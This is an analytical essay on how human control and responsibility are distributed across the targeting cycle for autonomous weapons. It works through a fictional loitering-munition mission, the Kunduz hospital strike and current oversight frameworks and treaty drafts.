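This is a second too long. With a veto, the operator can keep thinking during the dive. If the munition announces its target and then waits 15 seconds before diving, the attack takes 5 + 15 + 15 = 35 seconds. After subtracting 3 seconds for the command delay and the last 3 seconds of the dive, when a veto can no longer help, the operator has 15 + 15 − 3 − 3 = 24 seconds from the announcement to decide. That is 6 seconds more than the operator should need.

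Osei's calculation justifies a veto for this radar but not in general. If the radar usually transmitted for a full minute, consent would work, and there would be little excuse for not requiring it. Jamming would not be a good reason to choose a veto, because a jammer that blocks an operator's approval also blocks the order to stop.

### The commander's decision

In phase 4 the commander approves the match between weapon and target and assigns the mission to a unit. Stopping in this phase means withholding authority or granting it only under conditions. According to Roorda, commanders impose stricter limits on units they trust less to apply the rules themselves. The commander is responsible for the decision, which is recorded in the signed order.

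Dahl gives the mission to a drone unit under Lieutenant Colonel Ferris, with Sergeant Tamm as the operator. The order contains these terms:

| Subject | What the order says | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One radar of the approved type, while it is transmitting | Dahl |
| Search area | 10 km by 6 km, at least 15 km from the airport | Dahl |
| Search time | 03:10 to 03:50 | Ferris may shorten it; only Dahl may extend it |
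| Number of attacks | One munition, one attack | Dahl |
| Veto | The munition announces its target and waits 15 seconds before diving | Dahl |
| Abort for civilians | Someone sees a civilian, or a vehicle that may be civilian, within 100 meters of the radar | Nobody during the mission |
| Abort for position | The munition may be more than 50 meters from where it calculates it is | Nobody during the mission |
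| Recall | The transports have left the valley or cancelled their flight | Nobody during the mission |
| Lost link | Break off any attack, circle for three minutes, then fly to a marked site and self-destruct | Dahl |
| Stopping and resuming | Anyone on watch may order a stop, and Tamm sends it without asking; only Ferris may allow another attack | Dahl |

Under the conditions, an enemy who jams the link can make the munition break off, which would leave the transports exposed. Dahl therefore also orders the transports to turn back if the munition leaves while they are in the valley. Without that order, Tamm might hesitate to stop an attack for fear of losing an aircraft. Dahl has accepted the drawbacks of the conditions in advance, with more time to think than Tamm will have.

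Before activating the munition, Ferris must check that the order still matches the situation in the valley. If a column of refugees has entered since midnight, Ferris isn't obliged to launch just because Dahl signed the order.

### Control spread over the whole process

So far five people have shaped the mission or will carry it out, and three of them will never touch the munition. Ekelhof argues that this is normal and the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the operator.

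In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already approved the target and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot flies to the right place, presses the release when the computer suggests it, and never sees the compound. A satellite signal guides the bomb. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyze whether the attack is legal.

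Article 36, a British campaign group, says that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, doesn't exercise real control. By that standard the F-16 pilot may have none, although few people would call the jet an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof concludes that the right question is whether the armed forces as an organization control the important decisions. But the pilot still matters, because they could decide not to drop the bomb if headquarters called to say that the compound was empty.

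Deveraux, in the US Army War College monograph of January 2026, turns a similar idea into a proposal for American policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment without saying what a commander must do to meet that standard. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define this judgment across the whole engagement, and to worry less about what an operator can do after activation. His framework has four parts:

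- **Certification.** The planners and operators of autonomous weapons would need special training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority.** Policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. A division or joint task force might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions.** A checklist would make staff set flight paths, areas, kinds of target and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact.
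- **Accountability.** Units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks.

Deveraux says that under this proposal, a trained and certified staff that has finished planning a lawful attack has exercised the judgment needed to launch it. He warns against keeping release authority at very high levels because that would make a tactical weapon too slow to use.

The checklist would improve on a directive that relies mostly on the word "appropriate". But the proposal's main test of human control is whether qualified people followed a procedure. A staff could complete every item using a years-old satellite image, as may have happened with Minab. The policy also needs a test of what the staff knew, such as the age of their newest image.

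The American delegation in Geneva has pushed in a similar direction. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a campaigners' newsletter, reports that in March the delegation proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. Good faith is a particularly weak standard for planning, because people who trust an outdated file are usually acting in good faith.

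The main objection to distributed control is that no one person may have enough of it to prevent a mistake. The analyst may expect the lawyer to catch a bad target, while the lawyer assumes the analyst has checked the image and the operator trusts them both. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, insist that a person must remain the fail-safe, however well others have planned.

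Spreading control among more people does little good unless they have different information. Suppose four people in turn check each proposed target, and each misses 30 percent of those that should be rejected. If their errors are independent, fewer than 1 percent of those targets get past all four (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). But if all four rely on the same outdated image, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the share that gets through could be close to 30 percent.

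Distributed control also has an advantage when something goes wrong. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks only about the operator. It says people should also ask about the designers and the planner who authorized such strikes in remote areas. Asking about all of them is fairer to the operator, provided each had a definite decision to make.

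Roorda partly answers the worry that nobody has enough control. Whoever lets an attack continue past the last point at which it can be stopped must be convinced that its effects will be lawful. That person has to consider the current situation and how it may change, how the weapon behaves, how good the intelligence is and what the rules require. If they are not convinced, they must postpone or cancel the attack.

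Roorda puts that moment at launch for a weapon that finds its own targets, but this is right only if nobody can recall the weapon. In Dahl's mission, Ferris has to be convinced at launch, but Tamm can still stop the munition until late in the dive. For every foreseeable reason to stop, an order should name someone who will learn of it in time and can act without asking anyone else. If the planners can't find such a person, they should tighten the limits until that reason is unlikely to arise, or refuse the weapon.

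### A framework for finding gaps

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to find places where nobody has enough control. They treat accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The framework has three layers, and each needs some form of control before, during and after a weapon is used. The nine boxes in the table list the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use.

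| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The military's own targeting process | A review for parliament |
| People working with the weapon | Rules of engagement and an assigned area | A forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | A report that goes through the military police to prosecutors |
| The weapon itself | A setting that fixes how freely crews may fire | Feedback that guides some missiles | An assessment of the damage |

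Two of the framework's boxes for the period of use have gaps. No independent institution oversees a weapon while it is in use, because the military runs the targeting process. The middle box is also empty when a fully autonomous weapon is searching, because nobody directs its individual actions. The framework also reveals a weakness between missions. The Netherlands reviews its missions, but the lessons often don't reach the next mandate, because the UN or NATO writes it.

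In *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Schipper (2025) applied the framework to the Royal Netherlands Army, using three policy documents and eleven interviews with people in operational, legal and technical roles. Schipper found that the army's culture took the laws of war and lines of responsibility seriously, but identified three weak points. Thorough legal reviews of autonomous weapons before use are hard to carry out. The targeting cycle can hand authority to weapons that don't reliably meet legal requirements. Accountability weakens in the reviews afterwards.

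The framework helped locate these gaps but didn't provide a way to close them. Schipper also examined an addition called the Glassbox, which translates general norms into behavior that people can observe and audit. The Glassbox worked less well for distinction and proportionality. An auditor can check whether Dahl's munition stayed inside its area, but has no similar way to measure whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

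This student study covers a single army, and Schipper notes that nobody had yet tried the framework in real operations. The interviews are therefore better evidence of where Dutch practitioners expect problems than of how often those problems occur. The difficulty with legal reviews still matters, because Osei's recommendation and Dahl's approval both depend on somebody having tested the munition properly.

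In Dahl's mission, Tamm fills the middle box, but nobody outside the chain of command oversees the munition during its search. An outside inspector would have 24 seconds to judge each attack and could hardly provide useful oversight in that time. But the inspector could receive a copy of the signed order before launch, which would stop anyone from secretly changing the limits after a bad strike.

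## Control and responsibility during the strike and afterwards

At 03:05 General Dahl's munition is circling over the valley and cannot yet attack. A launch crew 40 km away flew it there and now hands control to Sergeant Tamm, whose station is closer. The launch crew remains responsible until Tamm accepts control. Tamm should not accept without the signed order and the codes for the stop command, because an operator without the codes could watch an attack but not stop it.

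Lieutenant Colonel Ferris looks at the valley road on video from a reconnaissance drone flown by another unit and puts that unit's crew on Tamm's radio channel. At 03:10 Ferris activates the munition. Tamm must now watch for the reasons to stop that Dahl listed. Ferris is still responsible for activating the weapon, and Dahl for its limits.

### From find to engage

**Find.** The munition detects nothing for eleven minutes. Tamm can recall it at any time, on an order from Ferris or a call from the reconnaissance crew, and the army would lose only the flight. Stopping the attack is easiest at this stage, when nobody yet knows where the radar is or who is near it.

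In the fix phase, the radar starts transmitting at 03:21:00, and by 03:21:05 the munition has recognized the radar's type and calculated its position. Only the software can realistically stop the attack in those five seconds, for instance if the signal comes from outside the search area. The engineers and testers are responsible for whether these checks work, and Captain Osei is responsible for relying on them.

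**Track.** The radar is parked, so this step takes no extra time. Tracking a moving launcher might take an hour and give an operator most of the useful time to examine it. It may also involve a handover between drones. If one drone loses a truck under trees, its crew have to report the loss. If another drone picks up a truck two minutes later, it may be a different truck, so the approval for the first should not carry over.

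**Target.** The legal check and the approval took place hours ago, so the only part of this step left is the 15-second wait that Dahl ordered. Tamm uses the wait to compare the picture with the order.

**Engage.** The dive starts at 03:21:20 and ends at 03:21:35. Dahl and Ferris are now too far from the button to stop the attack. Tamm can stop it by pressing the button no later than 03:21:29.

### The van and the broken link

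At 03:21:08 a van stops 60 meters from the radar. The reconnaissance crew need 15 seconds to notice it and decide that it may be civilian. It takes another 3 seconds for them to call "stop" and for Tamm to press the button, so Tamm presses it at 03:21:26, with 3 seconds to spare.

The command doesn't arrive, because the enemy started jamming at 03:21:18. But the munition treats five seconds without a signal as a lost link, and Dahl's order requires it to break off any attack when that happens. At 03:21:23, three seconds into the dive, it pulls up.

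The rule on lost links would have failed if the jamming had started slightly later. If the link had broken at 03:21:27.5, the five-second wait would have ended at 03:21:32.5, half a second too late for the munition to turn away. The jamming would also have blocked Tamm's command, which takes two seconds to arrive. With Tamm pressing at 03:21:26, neither safeguard would work if the link broke between 03:21:27 and 03:21:28. If Tamm had pressed three seconds later, this one-second gap would have grown to four seconds. Osei could have closed the one-second gap by having the munition wait four seconds instead of five, but more attacks would then have been lost to brief interruptions.

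In the table, "answers" means having to explain a decision. Whether anyone is also liable depends on the legal tests for each person.

| What happens | The van | Who answers, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| The link works and Tamm presses in time | Survives | Tamm, for a stop that the order required |
| The link fails at 03:21:18 | Survives | Dahl, for accepting that jamming can end an attack |
| The link fails at 03:21:27.5 | Hit | Osei and Dahl, for the gap between the two safeguards |
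| The link works, but Tamm asks Ferris for permission first | Hit | Tamm, for not following the order; Ferris too, if the unit normally expects crews to ask |
| The reconnaissance crew see the van but are not on the channel | Hit | Ferris, who set up the communications |
| The reconnaissance crew see the van and say nothing | Hit | That crew, and their own commander if nobody had told them to report it |

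Dahl's order tells the transports to turn back if the munition leaves the valley. It doesn't cover the current situation, in which the munition is still in the valley but can't attack because the link is down. Ferris notices this and keeps the remaining transports out of the valley.

The link returns at 03:23:05, before the three minutes of circling are over. Only Ferris may allow another attack. The van's driver is changing a tire, and the van leaves at 03:31. Ferris has the reconnaissance crew confirm that the road is empty and allows the munition to resume at 03:32. This decision is more Ferris's own than the first activation was, because Ferris makes it knowing that a civilian vehicle was just there. The radar transmits again at 03:36:00, Tamm sees no reason to stop, and the munition hits at 03:36:35.

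### When nobody planned for the target

Dynamic targeting would leave Dahl's staff only minutes for their checks. Suppose that at 03:28 the reconnaissance crew find a second radar, 2 km outside the search area, and expect it to drive away in ten minutes. Major Pinter needs four minutes to check the no-strike list and the latest images, Osei needs three to estimate the danger to civilians, and Dahl needs two to decide. Done one after another, these steps take nine minutes and leave one for the attack.

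If Pinter and Osei work at the same time, Dahl can decide after six minutes. But Dahl may then hear Osei's low estimate of civilian harm before Pinter has identified the building next to the radar. People in a hurry also tend to skip checks that usually find nothing, such as a search of the no-strike list.

Ferris can't extend the search area to save time, because the order lets only Dahl do that. Dahl refuses because Pinter's newest image of the place is two days old, and the radar drives off. A commander can stop an attack on a fleeting target by not approving it in time.

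### The hospital in Kunduz

In 2015, an American AC-130U, a crewed gunship that circles its target and fires from the side, attacked the Kunduz hospital for half an hour. It kept firing for 19 minutes after an American headquarters received a warning from the hospital's operator, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), even though a crewed aircraft with a working radio ought to be the easiest weapon to stop. The fullest account is *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* by Hickman (2016), the US Army general who led the inquiry.

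American special forces had been fighting in the city for almost four days with little rest. Their Afghan partners planned to clear a Taliban-held government compound, and the gunship was there in support. No approved plan specifically covered that night's operation, so the target had not gone through most of the early phases of the targeting cycle.

The hospital had been on the Pentagon's no-strike list for almost a year. At least 35 people had received its coordinates by email. But the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing, and a communications system failed on the way. An email with the hospital's location never reached the crew.

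The coordinates for the Afghans' target led the crew to an empty field, partly because the crew had moved away from a ground threat and their sensors had become less precise. They found a large compound about 300 meters away and asked whether it was the target. The controller on the ground, who relayed the ground commander's instructions, said yes within 15 seconds. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the compound.

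Later a crew member entered the coordinates again from directly overhead and found the real target. The crew asked for a description and was told that the target had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital also matched this description, so the crew went back to it.

They watched the building for 68 minutes before firing and saw people walking about and sitting in chairs, but nothing hostile. Lack of time was not the problem, and another hour might not have helped, because nobody was comparing the coordinates of the building on the screen with the no-strike list.

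| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:07 | The crew send the target's coordinates to their air headquarters, where nobody acknowledges or plots them |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:19 | MSF's country representative phones an officer at the special operations headquarters, who tells the operations center |
| Next few minutes | The center asks the crew for the coordinates, then whether they have hit the trauma center "to the south"; they reply that all their fire is on the T-shaped building |
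| 02:25 or 02:33 | The headquarters realizes that the T-shaped building is the hospital |
| 02:38 | The ground controller tells the crew to cease fire |
| 03:03 | A United Nations official phones NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan |

Hickman gives two times, 02:25 and 02:33, for when the headquarters understood the warning. If it was 02:25, the staff took 6 minutes to understand the warning and another 13 to get the firing stopped. If it was 02:33, they took 14 minutes to understand it and another 5 to get the firing stopped. In either case, the operations center was talking to the aircraft but never told it to hold or cease fire. The center's officer instead phoned the ground commander, whose controller then radioed the crew.

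The staff also chose their question to the crew badly. They assumed that the gunship was firing at the right compound and asked about stray damage to a different one. The crew answered truthfully, and both sides were reassured. Ordering a pause first and sorting out the coordinates afterwards would have meant losing a minute or two of fire against a building from which nobody was shooting. The gunship fired 211 rounds in about 30 minutes. If it fired at an even rate, roughly 130 of them came after the warning.

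The order to cease fire may have come too late to change anything. In one passage, Hickman writes that the last round was fired at the hospital at 02:37, a minute before the order. A round was then stuck in the overheated gun. The controller first cleared the crew to fire it at the hospital, then called "cease fire". The crew shot it into an open field.

MSF asked who would have been responsible for calling off an attack by an aircraft that had lost essential communications, and why that person didn't. Apparently, several people could have called it off but none had a definite duty to. The officer who took the call passed the information on, and the ground commander, who had the authority to stop the attack, was among the last to hear.

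After the inquiry, the American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, approved a recommendation that a headquarters that keeps the authority to approve something should also carry the risk, instead of leaving it to the unit below. The same rule would also suit autonomous weapons. If only Dahl may extend a search, Dahl's staff have to be awake and reachable while the munition is searching.

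CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, from the American headquarters for the region, reports that 16 people, including a general, were disciplined after the strike. Campbell's measures ranged from counseling and retraining to removal from command. He also sent five people out of Afghanistan. Others received reprimands in the United States, and three aircrew members went before boards that reviewed whether they should keep flying.

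The Kunduz strike shows that a radio link and a human crew are not enough to prevent a mistaken attack, though it doesn't show that people should be taken out of the process. It also supports one narrow kind of automation. The hospital's coordinates were in a database, and a program that checked every target against it before firing could have caught the mistake if the aircraft had a current copy. Such a program would be as useful on a crewed gunship as on an autonomous munition.

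### Damage assessment and the decision to attack again

Phase 6 starts when the munition hits the radar. American doctrine separates three questions: what the strike physically damaged, whether the target can still do its job, and how this affects the larger system the target belonged to.

Analysts can answer the first question from the reconnaissance drone's pictures, which show a burned truck and a fallen antenna. The second is harder because this radar never transmits for much longer than 40 seconds, so the end of its signal at 03:36:35 proves little by itself. For the third, they have to find out whether the enemy's missiles can use another radar, perhaps the one that drove away.

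Dahl's order allowed one munition and one attack, so a second strike would need a new decision from Dahl. The situation near the truck has also changed. Wounded soldiers there may be unable to fight, and medics or passers-by may be coming to help them. A second munition that searches for the same type of radar would not detect these changes. Dahl has no reason to attack again, because the objective was only to keep the radar from tracking the transports, and by 03:45 they are through the valley.

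Attackers who assess a strike from their own data tend to find what they expected. In Kunduz, somebody reported over the radio "large secondaries" (secondary explosions) on the building. These often indicate stored ammunition, but fuel or oxygen cylinders can also cause them. After a call at 04:25, an officer at the air headquarters reviewed the gunship's recording with a lawyer and, according to Hickman, believed that the strike had been procedurally correct. The recording showed a crew asking for permission and getting it, but people outside the military had to identify the building.

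An assessment of a strike needs reports from hospitals, aid groups and residents, who also need a number they can call during an attack to reach someone authorized to order a pause.

CNA also wants states to use assessments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit something by mistake. It suggests that if the autonomous ones do better, using them may count as a feasible precaution under Article 57. This is a sensible test, but it only works if armies count uneventful flights as carefully as strikes and look for mistakes that nobody has complained about.

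### Suspending a type of weapon

Suppose a week later another munition of the same type hits an ambulance. Ferris can stop using the type at once, and Dahl can stop its use throughout the operation. But NATO's members own most of the weapons their forces bring, so each government decides whether to ground its own stock. The American military, for example, grounded its Osprey aircraft for about three months after a fatal crash in 2023.

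The case for acting after one incident is stronger for software than for people. Other pilots may be competent even if one makes a bad mistake, but if software mistakes an ambulance for a radar truck, every munition with the same version will probably do the same in the same conditions.

One incident is weaker evidence of how often this happens. Suppose the tests predicted one mistake in 1,000 flights and the army has flown 200. Even if that rate is right, the chance of at least one mistake by now was 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The chance of two or more was under 2%, so a second incident would be strong evidence that the tests were wrong. But an army that waits for that evidence before suspending the weapon is letting more people die.

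Suspending a weapon also means losing its use. When the Air Force restricted the Patriots in 2003, it effectively removed a missile defense during a war. Dahl could choose a narrower restriction, such as allowing the munition only where there are no roads or only with an operator's consent.

The weapon should return to service once somebody has found the cause and tested the correction. Engineers can replay sensor data from the ambulance incident and earlier flights through the new software, which is far cheaper than flying thousands of tests. CNA's "crawl-walk-run" approach, which first uses autonomous weapons where targets are easy to tell from civilians, would also work for a weapon returning to service.

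Under the December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the CCW GGE on LAWS), states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The draft has no provision on suspending a weapon after an incident, so an army could keep using the unmodified version and still comply.

### What logs can and cannot settle

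The ground commander in Kunduz said that when he approved the strike, he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire and had stopped about 600 meters from its objective. The aircraft's video and the convoy's tracking data placed the convoy near the airfield, still more than 7 km from the objective. Without those records, investigators would have had to rely on the memories of tired officers.

The same records left other questions unanswered. Some of the radio audio was so garbled that investigators had to work out who was speaking and correct the transcript after listening again. They could not settle on one time for the headquarters' realization. The two sides also disagreed about how long the attack lasted. MSF concluded in its own review that it lasted about an hour.

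Recordings can't show what a person believed, either. Hickman inferred from the recordings that the ground commander had willfully broken the rules of engagement by ordering an attack that wasn't in self-defense. Senior commanders concluded that the errors were unintentional. Both conclusions can be right, because someone can knowingly exceed their authority and still not know that the target is a hospital.

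The log of Dahl's mission would have similar limits. It could prove that Tamm pressed the button at 03:21:26 and that the command never arrived, but no log could show who was in the van. For the 107 seconds without a link, the only record of the munition's behavior is in its own memory, which the strike at 03:36 destroys. The munition should therefore send that record as soon as the link returns.

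### Who investigates

Campbell brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate Kunduz. They and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and had access to classified material. The inquiry was serious, but Campbell decided which of its findings to accept, and he rejected several of the broader ones as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. Defining the cause narrowly tends to protect higher headquarters, whose mistakes usually happen earlier. MSF wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under Additional Protocol I, and said its request had gone unanswered.

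The CCW group's December 2025 draft would not have changed this. It would require states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents and acting on them, but it doesn't specify who should receive the reports or how soon, or require states to preserve the logs.

The draft's duty also covers only incidents that "may involve violations of IHL", so an army could decide that an accident broke no rule and take no further action. CNA cites an early study of self-driving cars, which were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash although they were never at fault. Investigators who looked only for broken rules would have found nothing to fix. Any strike by an autonomous weapon on something other than its intended target should prompt an inquiry.

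The most prominent inquiry of 2026 into an AI-assisted strike is the Pentagon's investigation of the missiles that hit the school in Minab on 28 February. The investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July.

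*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) and Erfan both summarize Bloomberg's account of the findings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Erfan adds that the staff cuts had gutted an office for protecting civilians, and that the military relied on the AI system for work that had once taken analysts hours.

According to EconoTimes, the inquiry was still unpublished in late October, almost eight months after the strike. After Kunduz, Campbell announced the main findings within eight weeks and the military released a redacted report within seven months. Publication matters more when software is involved, because the same program may be recommending targets elsewhere.

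### The whole targeting cycle

The table uses the people in Dahl's mission as examples. Each person is responsible for the decision listed beside them, and several may have to answer for the same strike.

| Phase | Means of stopping | Responsible person | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Rule out a class of targets or a use of autonomous weapons | Governments for the target sets; Dahl for the objectives | Council directive, commander's guidance, rules of engagement |
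| 2. Target development | Keep a target off the list, or let its entry lapse | Pinter for the file; Dahl for the approval | Target file with dated images, no-strike list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Reject the weapon or tighten its limits | Osei | Test results, estimate of civilian harm, any refusal |
| 4. Decision and assignment | Withhold approval or attach conditions | Dahl | Signed order |
| 5. Activation | Don't activate | Ferris | Time of activation, picture of the area, operator's acceptance |
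| 5. Find, fix and track | Recall the munition; automatic checks of area and position | Tamm for the recall; Osei for relying on the checks | Munition's log, radio recording |
| 5. Target and engage | Stop command until the last stopping moment | Tamm; anyone on watch for speaking up | Saved screen, times of sending and receipt |
| 5. Lost link | Automatic break-off, then self-destruction | Dahl for the rule; engineers for whether it works | Munition's stored log, sent when the link returns |
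| 5. Resuming after a stop | Refuse another attack | Ferris | Reason for resuming, latest picture |
| 6. Damage assessment | Refuse a second strike | Analysts for the finding; Dahl for the decision | Images, signals, reports from hospitals and residents |
| 6. After an incident | Restrict or suspend the weapon type | Ferris for the unit; Dahl for the operation; governments for their stocks | Suspension order, software version, tests of the correction |
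| 6. Investigation | Change the rules before the next mission | The authority that orders the inquiry | Preserved logs, witness statements, published findings |
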